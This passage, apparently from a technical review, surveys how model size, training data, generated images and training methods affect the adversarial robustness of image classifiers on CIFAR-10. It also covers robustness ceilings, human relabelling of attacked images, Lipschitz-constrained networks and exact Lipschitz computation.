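The added data must be relevant, however. Gowal and colleagues chose images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. When they added images they had selected themselves, robust accuracy rose from 57.3 per cent with 200,000 images to 59.1 per cent with 500,000, then fell to 58.9 per cent with a million. The last images added were those least like CIFAR-10.

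Robustness depended on how the parameters were arranged. Of two networks that each had about 147 million parameters and took about the same time to train, the one with 46 layers was more robust than the one with 28 wider layers, by 1.0 point without extra data and 0.7 points with it. The training method mattered more than size or depth. Using TRADES, a smoother activation function, averaging of the weights during training, and some smaller changes raised the robustness of the network with 186 million parameters from 52.9 to 56.9 per cent without extra data. Increasing its size to 267 million parameters then added only 0.3 points.

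Differences of this size are also hard to compare across laboratories. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce a published network with 63.6 per cent robust accuracy. They got 59.9 per cent using the description and the released code. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the effect of a sevenfold increase in network size in Gowal and colleagues' experiments.

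Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks of 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million generated images. A statistical model could predict a network's robust accuracy from these choices, relying most on generated data, the loss and the number of parameters. Results depended heavily on the loss and on weight averaging when training used no generated data, but adding it made those choices matter less and size matter more.

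For the best networks at each level of computation, they fitted the formula

robust accuracy = C × (computation)^0.01.

By this formula, ten times the computation raises accuracy from 60 to 61.4 per cent, and reaching 70 per cent would take about five million times as much. The second figure is only a rough estimate, since a slightly different exponent would change it enormously. The fit also combines networks trained with and without generated images, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that those trained with them improved faster.

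### Scaling with generated data

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the best accuracy rose from 44 per cent, with the method of Madry and colleagues, to 71 per cent in 2023. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised it to 73.7 per cent in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

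To separate the effects of size and data, they trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 to 100 million generated images. They used seven image generators of different quality. With few exceptions, each network met each image only once. They modelled the loss as

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and B and E depend on the quality of the images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while E is the loss that remains however large both become.

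For high-quality images, the best use of more computation is to increase the number of parameters N and the number of training images D at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, the best network has about 3.0 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.3 times as many images. The number of parameters per image therefore stays roughly constant or falls slightly.

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that the previous best network, which had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7 per cent, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. They used the same amount to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6 per cent. They also calculate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with only about 10 per cent more computation.

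These networks are largely outside the conditions of the law of robustness, which limits only networks that fit their training data below the noise level. A network that is trained on each image only once can hardly memorise its label, so its training error should stay close to its error on new images. The network that reached 73.7 per cent had about 365 million parameters and trained on 300 million different generated images, plus repeated copies of the original CIFAR-10 images, so it had little more than one parameter per image. With an effective dimension of 26, nd would be 7.8 billion, about 21 times the number of parameters. This does not violate the law, but large overparametrization was evidently not necessary for the best robust accuracy at the time.

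Single-pass training also avoids much of the robust overfitting that occurs when a network is trained on the same images many times. This and the greater variety of images are both plausible reasons added data help so much. The experiments do not separate the two because they did not compare many passes through a small set with a single pass through a large one, using the same amount of computation.

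### A ceiling that size does not remove

Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated their formula to unlimited data of perfect quality and found that robust accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they equate to running 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time for 3,000 years. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the fitted curve by almost nine orders of magnitude.

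They then asked whether the remaining 10 per cent was a failure of the networks. AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. They had three team members and the language model GPT-4 classify the altered versions of those images. If people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, the team members' average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

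Some of the altered images no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid, because too few of the four participants recognised the right class with enough confidence. The network and most of the participants made the same mistake on 39 per cent of these. An attack on a robust network can apparently turn a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of something else, even when it changes each colour value by at most 8/255.

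Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.5 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.5 per cent. So invalid images explain some of the gap to perfect accuracy, but most of the network's errors remain. The human estimate is rough because only three people took part, and all three co-wrote the study. People also struggled with many of the small, blurry originals. On average, they did 25 percentage points worse on the altered versions.

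Yang and colleagues concluded from the distances between training images that a perfectly robust classifier is possible at 8/255. Their calculation concerned a finite set of photographs, so the invalid images do not contradict it. But these images show that photographs far apart in the maximum norm can still have neighbours within the permitted distance that people would put in another class. A robust classifier that keeps the original label for such a neighbour scores higher on the benchmark but disagrees with people.

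Disturbances that do not seek out a network's weaknesses give a more favourable picture of size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested image models on random perturbations, masks, common image corruptions and several other alterations. The average share of successful attacks fitted the line

−13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters) + 141.18,

in per cent. Every tenfold increase in size therefore lowers it by about 13 points. It was close to 50 per cent for some small models such as ResNet50 and below 15 per cent for the largest, DINOv2-G.

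The line would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, within the range that Bubeck and Sellke gave for ImageNet. This agreement is probably a coincidence, because random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones. The models in the comparison also differed in architecture and training method, so the trend may not be due to size alone.

### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training limits steepness only indirectly. Béthune and colleagues instead built networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. If such a network has too few parameters for its noisy training data, it cannot fit the data by becoming steeper, so it would have small margins or leave some labels unfitted.

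*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports experiments on CIFAR-10 that test some of the possible limits separately. With the training set fixed, longer training helped three such networks less and less, until both their ordinary and their certified accuracy levelled off. More images helped, but each doubling of the data brought a smaller gain for a network of fixed size, and the benefit eventually faded. This is consistent with a capacity limit but does not prove one, since returns to data usually diminish anyway. A direct test would have to show that a larger network benefits from the same additional images.

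The paper also cites another group's network with a certified accuracy of 78.1 per cent. That group added a million generated images and selected them with a model trained on 940 million images, so the result depends on far more data than CIFAR-10 contains. The 78.1 per cent is not comparable with the 73.7 per cent of Bartoldson and colleagues. It is guaranteed against every perturbation up to a certain Euclidean length, while theirs is the accuracy under a set of maximum-norm attacks, which may have missed some adversarial examples.

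### Measured Lipschitz constants and width

Robust accuracy depends on a network's steepness, its margins and whether its answers are correct, whereas the law concerns the Lipschitz constant L. Researchers can compute L with certainty only for networks with few inputs. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) does this with interval arithmetic. The program divides the input region into boxes and calculates lower and upper limits for the slope in each. It discards boxes that cannot contain the steepest point and subdivides the others until the limits are close together. It rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the true value always lies between them.

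Two-layer ReLU networks with widths from 3 to 3,000 neurons were trained to fit eleven data points with one-dimensional inputs. The Lipschitz constant L rose with width up to a maximum at 21 neurons, then fell until the networks began to fit every point at 42 neurons, where it was close to 4. Beyond about 125 neurons it hardly changed. The steepest line between two neighbouring data points has a slope of about 4, and no function that fits both points can have a smaller L. The wide networks therefore came close to the smoothest possible fit, although they were not explicitly trained to be smooth.

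Here, extra parameters clearly do not make the trained function steeper, but the result hardly tests the law. With a single input, d is 1, so nd equals the number of points, which is eleven. A network of 42 neurons already has 127 parameters, far more than the law requires. The peak also came before the networks could fit the data, and the law may not apply to networks that cannot.

The same experiment shows that estimates from sampled gradients can be unreliable. CLEVER, a widely used statistical method, usually came within about 1 per cent of the true constant, but at one point while the widest network was training it returned about 127 when the true value was 2.4. On another tiny network, rounding errors caused three mathematically sound methods to give values 87 per cent too low.

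Interval arithmetic is impractical for photographs because halving a box along each of d input directions produces 2^d smaller boxes. That is 1,024 boxes for ten inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Zhou and colleagues could analyse an MNIST network only in a tiny region where no subdivision was needed.

For image classifiers, the evidence comes from attacks and sampled gradients, and whether wider networks appear more robust depends on what is measured and how they are trained. von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance to the decision boundary generally rises with width under ordinary training, while Wu, Chen and colleagues found that the loss becomes steeper with width when the TRADES penalty stays fixed. Both findings can be true because a wider network can have steeper scores and still be further from its decision boundary if its margins grow faster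 than its slopes.
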